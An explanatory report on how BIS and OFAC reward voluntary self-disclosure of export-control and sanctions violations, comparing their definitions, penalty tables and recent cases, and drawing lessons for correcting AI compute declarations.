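# Voluntary self-disclosure and reduced penalties in export-control and sanctions enforcement, and what they imply for correcting AI compute declarations

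## Export controls, sanctions and the case for rewarding disclosure

Voluntary self-disclosure is a firm's report to a government agency that it appears to have broken the law, made early and fully enough to earn credit under the agency's rules. US agencies invite such reports about violations of export controls, which restrict where goods, software and technology may go, and of economic sanctions, which restrict whom people and companies may do business with. A firm that finds a violation and reports it before the government learns of it can usually expect a smaller penalty than one that keeps quiet. AI chips are now among the most closely controlled American exports. Governments that want to track AI computing power would also face the export agencies' old problem that the party with the facts has something to lose by sharing them.

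### What the rules forbid and who enforces them

Export controls are usually license requirements rather than flat bans, and the offense is shipping without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system for "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. Its chip rules depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any subsidiary of a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS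 stopped presuming refusal for certain chips bound for China and began to judge applications case by case.

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent computing power from a data center in a third country, on chips that it could not buy. On November 16 BIS issued a rule to narrow that gap, and Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the rule. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that will provide a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much.

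The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign individuals, companies and organizations that may threaten US national security (Ripon Advance, *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List*, 2026). Exporters need a license to supply anyone on it, and BIS granted only 16 new licenses in the last three quarters of fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

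The foreign direct product rule extends US license requirements to certain foreign-made goods produced with specified American technology or software, or with factory equipment derived from either. A chip made in Taiwan with American tools can therefore need a US license to be shipped to China.

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. They bar Americans from dealing with listed people, companies and governments, usually freeze any of their property that Americans hold, and in a few cases ban nearly all trade with a country. Sanctions and export controls overlap, so a single sale of servers to Iran can violate both.

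BIS and OFAC impose civil penalties. BIS also has agents who investigate crimes, but only the Justice Department can prosecute, and its National Security Division handles these cases. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosures* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Division moved from its own policy on companies that disclose their own violations to a department-wide one. Under that policy, a company that comes forward may receive a declination, a written decision not to charge it.

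### Innocent mistakes, willful crimes and the maximum penalty

A firm can break these rules without meaning to. The central prohibition in BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the export regulations, covers any transaction the regulations forbid, whatever the exporter knew or intended, a standard known as strict liability. A company can face a civil fine because a clerk entered the wrong classification code or a sales office missed a change of ownership at a customer, though intent still affects the size of the fine. A few offenses in the same part do depend on state of mind. Evasion requires intent, and dealing in goods that someone else exported illegally requires knowledge.

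A firm can also face civil liability for transfers made by others. Exyte, a German builder of chip factories, agreed to pay $1.5 million over 13 transfers to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker and an Entity List company. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99-Related Violations in China* (2026) reports that outside distributors made the transfers within China and that BIS charged Exyte with causing them. The goods fell into EAR99, the catch-all category for items with no control number of their own.

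Criminal liability requires willfulness, roughly meaning that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An individual who willfully violates the export regulations or sanctions law faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

The maximum civil penalty for an export-control violation is the greater of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction. For most sanctions programs, it is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, according to the sanctions regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Both dollar figures date from January 2025. Agencies normally raise them each year for inflation, but the 2025 government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October price data that the statute requires. The White House budget director therefore told agencies to keep using the 2025 levels (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation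 Adjustments for 2026*). The official text in eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* still showed the same export figure in August 2026.

The fixed sum hardly matters for chips, because twice the transaction's value exceeds it once the transaction is worth more than about $187,000, and sales of AI servers easily pass that mark. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for exports to an Entity List company. BIS described this as the statutory maximum, which implies that the shipments were worth half that amount, about $126 million.

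BIS's enforcement chief told a House subcommittee that these ceilings are too low to punish or deter enough, and contrasted them with the roughly $1.2 million per violation available under the law on arms exports (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). But the two laws allow the same fine for any deal above about $636,000, because the arms-export ceiling is also the greater of a fixed sum and twice the transaction, as the table of penalties in Goetz (2025) shows. A higher multiplier would change more than matching the arms-export ceiling. A bill from Congressman Keith Self would raise the multiplier from two to four and set the fixed sum at $1.2 million (Office of Congressman Keith Self 2025, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to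 the legislative tracker wtfvote.us (*To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2025). The ceiling also affects the incentive to disclose, because a discount saves a company less when the full penalty is smaller.

### Why the agencies want firms to report themselves

BIS sees little of the trade it regulates. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 license applications, which covered only exporters who chose to apply. Its officers completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after shipment, to see whether the goods were where they should be. In the same year BIS closed 53 administrative cases, and its investigations led to 65 criminal convictions. The enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million. Peters told Congress that its resources were "spread thin" and that violators were exploiting its small staff by diverting more goods through more complicated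 networks. The president's budget for 2026 had called for more than doubling the enforcement arm's funding. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that by December of that year, proposed cuts to the bureau's budget were drawing protest from both parties.

More inspectors would be of limited help. The Exyte goods were of the least controlled kind, and they changed hands inside China between a distributor and a factory. An official in Washington has almost no way to notice such a sale, but the supplier may have the purchase order on file. Winkler (2026), in *From Compliance Department to Counterintelligence Function*, quotes the National Security Division describing companies as "at the forefront of protecting the national security of the United States", and interprets the phrase as assigning them a task.

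The other reason to reward disclosure is speed. A prompt telephone call may stop a chip before it reaches a weapons laboratory, which a later fine cannot do. Under the BIS regulations, if a shipment has left the country without the required license but might still be kept out of the wrong hands, the exporter should contact the enforcement office immediately and send the written notice later. Even when the goods are gone, a report can be useful as intelligence, because a distributor that diverted one supplier's goods has probably diverted another's. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice, 2023) points out that disclosures alert the agencies to activities that may threaten national security.

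When it wrote its enforcement guidelines, OFAC described the lower starting penalty for those who disclose as an incentive to come forward. In February 2026 it opened a website for filing reports and promised quicker acknowledgment and clearer communication (*Launch of Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal*, 2026).

Reduced penalties for disclosure appeal mainly to companies that have a compliance department and a reputation to protect, and offer little to smugglers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people, including a Super Micro co-founder who sat on its board, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, no leniency policy was likely to persuade the co-founder to disclose. A company can still report what its own people have done, but under the BIS rules a disclosure counts only if senior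 management knows of it and authorizes it, which is awkward when the suspect is part of senior management.

### Mitigation, safe harbor and amnesty

US export and sanctions agencies mostly reward voluntary disclosure with penalty mitigation rather than immunity. The agency may reduce the penalty at its discretion, but the violation stays on record and the firm remains liable. For instance, when a firm makes a qualifying disclosure, OFAC can halve the base amount from which it starts calculating a proposed penalty.

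A safe harbor guarantees no penalty, or a small fixed one, to anyone who meets conditions known in advance. Under US federal tax law, for example, a taxpayer who files a corrected return before the tax authority makes contact about an audit owes the missing tax and interest but no accuracy penalty, unless the original return was fraudulent. An amnesty forgives past violations for those who come forward during a limited period. Several US states have offered one for unpaid taxes, waiving penalties for a few months. Because a safe harbor stays open, firms can plan around it. They may audit their books more often, or they may put off correcting errors.

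In the United States, voluntary self-disclosure can reduce penalties in civil export-control and sanctions cases, but it does not guarantee a safe harbor. Under the BIS regulations, the enforcement office alone decides how much weight a disclosure gets. Other facts may outweigh the disclosure, and the office may still refer the case for prosecution. The policy gives the discloser no right enforceable in court.

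Exyte paid a penalty even though it had disclosed its violations and cooperated. Lawyers at Troutman took the settlement as confirmation that BIS will fine firms even when they disclose, if the case touches a major policy concern such as semiconductors or the Entity List, particularly if the firm's compliance program was weak. They also warned that companies may prefer to fix their problems in private if the government punishes disclosers more aggressively. BIS's discretion over penalties may therefore discourage some disclosures, but it also lets the agency treat a careless firm differently from a cynical one.

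### From shipments to declarations

A compute declaration is a firm's or state's formal statement of what AI chips and data-center capacity it holds, where they are and, in some proposals, what it uses them for. Its recipient faces the same problem BIS faces with exports, because the declarer can count the chips far more easily than any inspector can.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but holds 108,000. Its accountants may have overlooked a leased hall, or kept listing a delivery as in transit after it arrived. Or its managers may have kept 8,000 chips off the books for a year, trained a model on them, and heard last week that inspectors were coming. The company would file the same correction in either case. Should it be spared a penalty if it corrects the figure before inspectors find the error?

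Promising no penalty gives a firm every reason to correct its declaration as soon as it finds a mistake, but it would also let managers who deliberately hid a year of training keep whatever they gained. The American approach avoids giving those managers a guarantee by reducing penalties for disclosure without promising to waive them. However, this leaves firms that made honest mistakes unsure what penalty they will face if they report them.

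Export law adds a complication, because it already requires some corrections. Under the BIS regulations, a statement to the bureau remains in effect, and anyone who has made one must notify BIS in writing immediately on learning that any material fact has changed. If compute declarations carried the same duty, a firm that knew of an error and delayed reporting it would commit a new violation, and a safe harbor would have to specify whether it covered the delay as well as the original mistake.

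## What makes a disclosure voluntary

Under US export-control and sanctions rules, a disclosure can count as voluntary even if the company made it because it feared discovery. BIS and OFAC look mainly at what the government already knew when it received the disclosure. But their tests for this differ, so the same disclosure can earn credit from one agency and none from the other.

### How BIS defines it

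Under section 764.5 of the export regulations, BIS's *Voluntary self-disclosure*, a report is voluntary only if it reaches the bureau's Office of Export Enforcement before the prior-knowledge bar applies. The bar applies once any US government agency has both learned "the same or substantially similar information from another source" and begun an investigation or inquiry in connection with it. A tip that nobody has acted on does not trigger the bar. An inquiry that began with the firm's own report does not trigger it either, because the information did not come from another source.

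A firm often cannot tell whether an agency has opened an inquiry. If it spends three months deciding whether to report, it may lose credit for voluntary disclosure and only find out later.

Senior management must have authorized the report, and the company gets credit only for what it includes. If it discloses four illegal shipments and leaves out a fifth, it gets no credit for the fifth, but the omission is not a new violation unless another rule required the company to report that shipment.

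### How OFAC defines it

OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* define voluntary self-disclosure as a "self-initiated notification" to OFAC by someone who committed or took part in an apparent violation. The notification must come before or at the same time as OFAC or any other federal, state or local agency or official discovers the violation. A firm that notifies OFAC later loses credit even if no one has opened an inquiry. It also loses credit if an official has already discovered a "substantially similar" violation, meaning one from the same series or pattern of conduct. If a state bank examiner finds one forbidden payment from an Iranian customer, the firm may be too late to get credit for reporting 19 others like it.

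OFAC also gives no disclosure credit if:

- a third party had to tell OFAC about the violation because it blocked or rejected the transaction, and did so;
- the disclosure contains false or misleading information;
- the disclosure is materially incomplete, even with the information the firm supplied later;
- the firm did not initiate the disclosure, for example because a federal or state official suggested or ordered it;
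- an employee made the disclosure without senior management's authorization;
- the firm was only answering a subpoena or other inquiry from OFAC, or applying for a license.

OFAC gave its reasons in the final rule notice, *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009). Several trade groups had asked it to credit any disclosure made in good faith. OFAC answered that it could not tell good faith from bad, and that it was easier to ask whether it would have learned of the violation anyway. It kept the word "suggested" because bank regulators often tell a bank to report something without formally ordering it to. It also rejected a proposal to credit any report that arrived before it had formally proposed a penalty, because firms could then have waited for a subpoena before disclosing.

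IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school, took tuition payments from two sanctioned parents. It got no credit for voluntary disclosure because it had not told OFAC about the payments before OFAC began investigating them, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn.

OFAC's definition excludes firms that wait until it starts asking questions. But a firm that has known of a violation for three years can still qualify by reporting it a week before any official finds out, because the definition sets no deadline based on when the firm discovered the violation. BIS tells firms to notify it "as soon as possible" after they discover a significant violation, but gives no number of days.

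OFAC can be harsher than BIS on a partial disclosure. In the example of the five shipments, BIS could still give credit for the four that the company reported, while OFAC could find the whole disclosure materially incomplete. OFAC also excludes disclosures that contain false or misleading information, but it said it would consider all the circumstances before denying a firm credit for that reason.

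Neither definition mentions foreign governments. OFAC's omission looks deliberate, since its guidelines define "regulator" elsewhere to include foreign officials. If police in Malaysia search a chip distributor's warehouse, the distributor may still be able to make a voluntary disclosure to US agencies, at least until the information reaches American officials.

A sale that violates both export controls and sanctions calls for reports to both BIS and OFAC, preferably on the same day. If the firm tells BIS first, its later report to OFAC may not count as voluntary, because another federal agency already knew of the violation. OFAC may treat a disclosure to another agency as if the firm had made it to OFAC, but it decides case by case. In 2009, OFAC added "or at the same time" to its definition of voluntary self-disclosure to cover firms that file with two agencies at once.

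### The BIS procedure

A firm that finds a significant violation can contact BIS before it finishes investigating. It first sends a short initial notification that names the discloser and a contact person and describes the general nature and extent of the suspected violations. The Office of Export Enforcement replies in writing with the date it received the notification, and BIS uses that date to decide whether the firm came forward in time.

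The firm then has 180 days to deliver a full narrative. If it meets the deadline, BIS treats everything in the narrative as disclosed on the date of the initial notification, including violations the notification did not expressly mention. Suppose a server maker reports two suspicious sales on March 1. In April BIS receives a tip about a third sale and opens an inquiry, and in May the company's lawyers find that sale too. If a narrative covering all three sales arrives by August 28, BIS treats the third as disclosed on March 1.

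Missing the deadline is not a violation, but it can reduce or eliminate the credit. The office's director can grant more time if the firm asks before the deadline and shows that it started promptly and has worked as fast as it reasonably could. In return, the director may require the firm to agree to pause the statute of limitations, so that the government does not run out of time to bring a case, or to make interim improvements to its compliance program.

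BIS recommends that the firm review the five years before its initial notification. A shorter review may miss older violations, and those earn no credit if investigators find them later. The narrative should explain how and when each violation happened, and give the quantity, value and classification of the goods. It should also identify every person and company involved, in the United States or abroad, so a firm disclosing a diverted shipment of chips would give BIS the names and addresses of the middlemen. Supporting documents, such as invoices, shipping records and internal memos, should accompany the narrative.

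An official with authority to sign for the company must certify that everything in the disclosure is true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The ban on false statements to BIS and the duty to tell BIS when the facts change also apply to the disclosure.

BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* forbids anyone to sell, store, use, transport, finance or service an item while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A company that has reported an illegal export would struggle to deny knowing about it. If its servers are in the wrong data center, it may not send an engineer to repair them without BIS's permission, and that permission does not excuse the original violation. To bring the goods back to the United States, the company only has to notify the enforcement office.

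Until 2024, only someone who had made a voluntary disclosure could ask for this permission. Now anyone who has notified BIS of the violation can ask, such as a warehouse company whose customer left an illegally exported server in its building.

After BIS investigates a significant violation, it may take no action, send a warning letter, try to settle, bring formal charges or refer the case to the Justice Department.

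### Minor and significant violations

Until September 2024, the export regulations set out a single procedure for every disclosure. BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) then added a faster track for minor or technical violations. BIS had already introduced this track through policy memos. It wanted to resolve small cases quickly and spend its limited resources on serious ones.

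A violation is minor or technical if it involves none of the aggravating factors in BIS's penalty guidelines, and significant if it involves at least one. BIS's examples of minor violations include an immaterial error in an export filing, records lost in a flood, and using one license exception where another was available. For a minor violation, the firm sends a short report, which can be a spreadsheet. BIS usually responds within 60 days of the final submission, either by taking no action or by sending a warning letter.

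Firms can also combine minor violations into one report each quarter. Read literally, the rule allows this only for violations that occurred in the preceding quarter, so a firm that finds a two-year-old paperwork error would have to report it separately.

The system's weakness is that the firm itself decides whether a violation is significant. Whether a wrong classification code was a mistake or an attempt to evade the license requirement depends on what people inside the company knew, and the company has a reason to prefer the innocent explanation. BIS tells firms that are unsure to use the procedure for significant violations. If it suspects aggravating factors behind a short report, it can demand a full narrative, due 180 days after the request.

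BIS reported receiving nearly 30 percent more significant disclosures in the 12 months after it announced its new policies than in the 12 months before. But those policies also made it riskier to stay silent, so the faster track may not have caused the increase.

### Applying the definitions to hard cases

Suppose a distributor sells AI servers to a buyer that turns out to belong to a sanctioned company. A bank in New York notices the connection while handling the payment, freezes the money and reports the payment to OFAC, as required. Under OFAC's definition, which leaves no room for discretion, the distributor can no longer get voluntary-disclosure credit, even if it filed before the bank did and knew nothing of the bank's report. Under the same definition, the distributor keeps its credit if the bank was required to report the payment but never did.

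Banks, exporters and securities firms each complained that this exclusion singled out their industry. OFAC replied that it did not need to reward reports of violations it would hear about anyway, and that it could subpoena any further details. That argument is weaker when the bank has seen one payment and the distributor knows of ten similar sales. OFAC partly addresses this by offering a smaller reduction to firms that cooperate substantially but do not qualify for disclosure credit.

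BIS might still give the distributor credit for disclosing the same sale. OFAC has learned of the transaction, but under the export rules, the government's prior knowledge rules out credit only if a US agency has also begun an inquiry.

It is harder to judge whether a disclosure is voluntary when a newspaper has already reported the violation. The company may still get credit from BIS until an agency has learned the information and started an inquiry, though an export agent could do both on the morning the story appears. For OFAC, credit depends on whether an official has "discovered" the violation, and the guidelines do not explain how much an official must know. An article that names the seller, the buyer and the goods probably leaves little to discover. If it mentions only unnamed American chips in a Russian factory, OFAC would have to use its judgment.

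The timing was even closer for Extreme Networks, an American networking company whose Russian subsidiary supplied a Russian missile maker. An internal whistleblower raised concerns in April 2022, and the company investigated, then reopened its investigation after receiving more allegations. In October a journalist contacted the company with further information. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026) reports that the company went to the Justice Department days before the article came out. The department, which has its own test for criminal cases, ruled the disclosure untimely because the company had acted in anticipation of the article.

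OFAC nevertheless treated the case as voluntarily self-disclosed, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026). The two decisions are consistent with the different tests. A journalist is not a government official, and OFAC's definition does not depend on whether a firm expected exposure.

If an employee has tipped off the government but no agency has opened an inquiry, the firm can still get credit from BIS for voluntary disclosure. Section 764.5 does not define "inquiry", however, and an agent who telephones the employee to ask for documents may already have started one. At OFAC the firm probably can no longer get this credit, because an official now knows about the violation, although a very vague tip might not count as discovery. OFAC does not treat the employee's report as a disclosure by the firm, and it refused to require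 whistleblowers to tell management first.

The Justice Department gives companies more time when an employee reports both internally and to the department. The company can still qualify if it discloses within 120 days of the internal report, according to the National Law Review.

A warning from a supplier does not disqualify a firm under either definition, because the supplier is not part of the government. OFAC's requirement that a disclosure be "self-initiated" could in theory exclude disclosures prompted by private parties, but its definition mentions only prompting by government agencies and officials. The greater risk is that the supplier reports first. BIS allows anyone who learns of a violation to report it, and a supplier that took part in the sale may want credit for itself. BIS says it will investigate any disclosure that indicates a significant violation, so the prior-knowledge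 bar may already apply to the firm that files second.

A company can also inherit violations from a business it buys. OFAC's definition covers disclosures by someone who committed or took part in a violation, and a new owner may have done neither. In practice, OFAC does give parent companies credit for reporting on subsidiaries they have bought. Willkie's *Wisconsin-based company settles Iran-related apparent violations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OFAC treated Rice Lake, a Wisconsin maker of scales, as having voluntarily disclosed Iran-related violations in a case that involved Dini Argeo, an Italian company Rice Lake had acquired in 2016.

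Neither BIS nor OFAC automatically denies credit because an acquired company's former managers knew about the violation for years. But if BIS had learned of the violation from another source and begun an inquiry before the deal closed, the new owner's disclosure also comes too late to count as voluntary. The Justice Department separates the buyer's conduct from the acquired company's more explicitly than either agency. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a case in which prosecutors declined to charge a private equity firm that had disclosed an acquired company's violations promptly after closing, while the acquired company received a non-prosecution agreement.

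Finally, a firm might send a one-line notice to secure an early disclosure date. "We may have violated the export regulations" would not satisfy BIS, because an initial notification has to describe the general nature and extent of the violations. A sentence identifying the product, the customer, the period and the suspected problem might be enough, if it comes with a contact person's details. The firm could then use the 180 days to investigate the rest.

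If a firm reported a few misclassified cables in its notice and then described a large chip-diversion scheme in its narrative, BIS would have more discretion. The rule protects violations that the notice did not expressly mention, but only if the notice met the requirements. BIS could argue that a notice about cables did not describe the general nature and extent of what the firm suspected, especially if managers already knew about the chips.

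OFAC also accepts early notices if a sufficiently detailed report follows within a reasonable time, generally 180 days. However, its definition of voluntary self-disclosure does not include BIS's express promise to treat violations the firm discovers later as disclosed on the date of the first notice. A firm that is still investigating therefore has good reason to describe the suspected pattern of conduct broadly in its first notice to OFAC and to send further findings as it makes them.

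## How disclosure lowers a civil penalty

Disclosure lowers a fine mainly by lowering the base penalty, the figure BIS or OFAC starts from. The base penalty depends on whether the firm voluntarily disclosed the violation and whether the case is egregious, meaning especially serious. Disclosure generally cuts the base penalty by at least half, but a finding that the case is not egregious can cut it by much more. The agency then adjusts the figure for other facts, such as the quality of the firm's compliance program.

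### The base penalty

When a firm settles, BIS's *Administrative Enforcement Proceedings* provides for these base penalties for each violation:

| BIS | Non-egregious case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | Up to half the statutory maximum |
| Not disclosed | Up to the transaction value | Up to the statutory maximum |

The statutory maximum is $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater.

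OFAC's table looks similar. For most sanctions programs, eCFR showed these amounts in June 2026:

| OFAC | Non-egregious case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | Half the transaction value, but no more than $188,850 | Half the statutory maximum |
| Not disclosed | The "schedule amount", but no more than $377,700 | The statutory maximum |

OFAC finds the schedule amount by rounding each transaction's value up to the top of its band. The bands end at $1,000, $10,000, $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. For transactions of $200,000 or more, the cap sets the base penalty at $377,700.

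Because of the rounding, disclosure to OFAC can cut the base penalty by more than half. A $200,000 sale has a base penalty of $377,700 if OFAC finds it and $100,000 if the seller reports it, a reduction of almost three-quarters. When OFAC wrote the guidelines, a commenter asked it to narrow this gap. OFAC refused because it wanted the base penalty in a disclosed non-egregious case to be at most half that in a similar undisclosed case.

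OFAC's table sets the starting amount of a penalty, while BIS's sets only a maximum for that amount, so BIS does not guarantee that disclosure will lower it. Under its table, BIS could start at $400,000 for one firm's undisclosed $1 million sale and at $500,000 for another firm's disclosed $1 million sale.

BIS last revised its guidelines in September 2024, according to the text in force on June 4, 2026. OFAC reorganized its penalty rules in September 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that OFAC created a new part of its regulations, the Sanctions Penalties Regulations, and then removed the provisions it replaced. The firm describes this as a change in the provisions' location. The OFAC table lists the amounts in force before the move.

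### What BIS changed in 2024

Until September 2024, BIS also used bands and caps in non-egregious cases, limiting the base penalty to $125,000 for a disclosed violation and $250,000 for an undisclosed one. In BIS's example, a firm that disclosed a non-egregious violation involving a $100 million transaction would have faced a penalty of no more than $125,000. BIS concluded that such penalties were too small to deter violations or persuade companies to invest in compliance.

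BIS therefore dropped the bands and caps and made the base penalty an amount "up to" a limit based on the transaction value. The ceiling for the disclosed $100 million transaction rose from $125,000 to $50 million. Base penalties fell in some small cases. A $100,000 transaction used to have a schedule amount of $170,000, and its base penalty is now at most $100,000.

For large deals, the change made disclosure both more expensive and more valuable. A company that reported a non-egregious $100 million violation used to save $125,000 on its base penalty. Now it can save up to $50 million, but it may still face a $50 million penalty after coming forward.

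### When a case is egregious

Both agencies define an egregious case as a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. Neither uses a points system or a threshold. At BIS, the director of the Office of Export Enforcement decides whether a case is egregious, and since 2024 has not needed the assistant secretary's agreement. At OFAC, the director or deputy director decides.

The agencies give substantial weight to four matters:

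- whether the firm acted willfully or recklessly;
- how much its managers knew about the conduct;
- how much harm the conduct did to the aims of the controls or sanctions;
- the firm's own characteristics, such as its size and experience.

Recklessness includes ignoring warning signs and failing to take even minimal care. Officials also consider whether anyone hid the conduct, whether it was part of a pattern, and how senior the people involved were. Awareness is separate from willfulness, because a manager can know all about a sale without knowing that it is illegal.

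OFAC gives particular weight to willfulness or recklessness and to awareness of the conduct. BIS gives particular weight to these factors and also to harm, which probably makes its test harder on chip exporters. To judge harm, BIS may consider how sensitive the item is, why the government controls it, what restrictions apply to the recipient, and whether BIS would have presumed denial of a license application. Sending advanced chips to an Entity List company could count as harmful by most of these measures even if the exporter was merely careless.

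BIS takes account of cases in which one innocent error causes many violations. For example, a firm that assigns the wrong classification code to a server and then ships it 20 times commits 20 violations because of one mistake.

BIS's 2024 revision left an ambiguity in its test for whether a case is egregious. The bureau gives substantial weight to "Factor D", which it labels individual characteristics. But the same revision made Factor D a firm's deliberate failure to disclose and moved individual characteristics to Factor E. The label suggests that BIS forgot to update the letter. If the letter is right, a deliberate failure to disclose could help make a case egregious.

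### Twenty shipments of AI servers

Suppose a manufacturer sends 20 shipments of AI servers, each worth $500,000, to a buyer that both export controls and sanctions forbid it to supply. The shipments are worth $10 million in total. Twice the value of each shipment is $1 million, so the statutory maximum is $20 million at either agency. The base penalties would be:

| Type of case | BIS | OFAC |
|---|---|---|
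| Non-egregious, disclosed | Up to $5 million | $3,777,000 |
| Non-egregious, not disclosed | Up to $10 million | $7,554,000 |
| Egregious, disclosed | Up to $10 million | $10 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | Up to $20 million | $20 million |

OFAC's figures are lower in non-egregious cases because it caps the amount it counts for each shipment. Half the value of each shipment is $250,000, but OFAC counts only $188,850, which comes to $3,777,000 for all 20 shipments.

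Disclosure halves the base penalty whether or not the case is egregious. At BIS, a non-egregious finding also halves it. A company that deliberately smuggled the servers and then disclosed it would therefore have the same $10 million ceiling as a careless company that BIS caught. At OFAC, a non-egregious finding cuts the base penalty by 62 percent, more than disclosure does.

The number of shipments can matter even more. If the same $10 million of servers left in 200 shipments of $50,000, BIS's ceiling for an undisclosed egregious case would rise to about $75 million, because the fixed sum of $374,474 would apply to each shipment. Its ceiling for an undisclosed non-egregious case would still be $10 million.

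If all the servers left in a single shipment, OFAC's base penalty in a non-egregious case would be $188,850 with disclosure and $377,700 without. In an egregious case it would be $10 million with disclosure and $20 million without. The company would save less than $200,000 by disclosing a non-egregious violation, but at least $9.8 million by persuading OFAC that the violation was not egregious.

This complicates the decision to disclose, because a full disclosure includes internal records that may be the best evidence that the company acted willfully. Suppose BIS would have treated the 20 shipments as careless if it had found them itself, but treats them as egregious after reading the company's emails. The penalty ceiling is $10 million either way, so the company has gained nothing from the disclosure discount.

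The figures also assume that the company settles before BIS files formal charges. In such settlements BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If the two sides cannot agree, BIS can pursue every violation. One export with the wrong classification code can involve three violations: the unlicensed export and two false statements in the export filing. The 20 shipments could then produce 60 violations and a penalty of up to $60 million.

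### From the base penalty to the fine

Both agencies next consider how the firm behaved before and after the violation. A good compliance program can lower the fine and a poor one can raise it. BIS also considers whether the program uncovered the violation. Both agencies then look at whether the firm stopped the conduct immediately, found its causes, informed senior management and improved its controls.

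Cooperation means giving the agency complete information promptly and looking for related violations. A firm can also cooperate by agreeing to pause the statute of limitations, although neither agency counts a refusal against it. BIS gives further credit to firms that help it investigate others. A server maker that identifies the middleman who diverted its goods may therefore earn a reduction beyond the one for its own disclosure.

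The factors that help make a case egregious can count again at this stage. Harm, for example, can raise the fine within either class. BIS may lower the fine if it would probably have granted a license for the export. Chip exporters may find that easier to argue now that BIS no longer presumes it will deny licenses for certain chips bound for China.

A firm's past violations also affect the penalty. OFAC generally looks back five years from the date of the transaction. BIS did the same until 2024, when it removed the limit. If a company buys another business, takes reasonable steps to find and fix that business's earlier violations, and discloses them, BIS typically does not hold them against the buyer in later cases.

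OFAC specifies percentages for two of its adjustments to the base penalty. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, and 25 to 40 percent if a firm cooperates substantially but does not qualify for disclosure credit. OFAC intended the second reduction to give such firms much, but not all, of the benefit of a voluntary disclosure.

In the server example, substantial cooperation would reduce the base penalty for an undisclosed non-egregious case from $7,554,000 to between about $4.5 million and $5.7 million. A company that had disclosed would start at $3,777,000, which is about $0.8 million to $1.9 million lower, before any further reduction OFAC gave it for cooperating.

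BIS had percentage ranges for some mitigating factors too, but deleted them in 2024. It now says only that the factors may raise or lower the base penalty, depending on how they combine. Neither agency can impose a penalty above the statutory maximum.

### Outcomes short of a fine

Many cases are closed before the penalty tables are applied. BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* (2025) describes many apparent violations as isolated events, good-faith misreadings of the rules or simple carelessness. BIS often closes such cases with a letter if there are no aggravating factors.

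BIS uses a no-action letter to tell a firm that it is closing its investigation without a penalty. It always sends one when it takes no action on a voluntary disclosure, but sending one is otherwise optional. In a warning letter, BIS describes the apparent violation and urges the firm to comply. It may send one when it thinks a firm has been careless but does not deserve a fine. Neither letter is a final ruling that the firm broke the law, and BIS can reopen the matter if it learns something new.

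BIS can also settle a case without a fine if it is too serious for a warning letter but is not egregious and did no serious harm to national security. The company accepts conditions such as staff training, along with a suspended denial order, which would take away some or all of its right to export. Suspending the order lets the company keep trading but gives it a strong reason to meet the conditions. When BIS imposes a fine, it can suspend or defer payment during a probation period.

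OFAC can likewise take no action. It can also send a cautionary letter, which raises concerns without ruling on whether the firm broke the law, or issue a Finding of Violation, which is a formal ruling without a fine.

Disclosure makes a lenient outcome more likely but does not guarantee one, even when the sums are small. Rice Lake, a scale maker, reported Iran-related violations and still paid $60,764 for eight of them, according to Willkie.

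### Two OFAC cases from 2026

TradeStation, an online brokerage in Florida, let customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea make 481 trades worth $4,442,645. OFAC (2026) traced the problem to an employee who switched off a firewall to install an update and failed to switch it back on. The firewall stayed off for almost a year. A backup control also failed for users of the mobile app, because it checked the location of TradeStation's server in the United States instead of the customer's. TradeStation found the failures in June 2022, reviewed its transactions and reported the trades.

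OFAC classed the case as non-egregious and voluntarily disclosed, so the base penalty was $2,221,322, half the value of the trades. Without disclosure it would have been at least $4.4 million, because OFAC's schedule rounds up the value of any trade below its cap, and all of these trades were below it.

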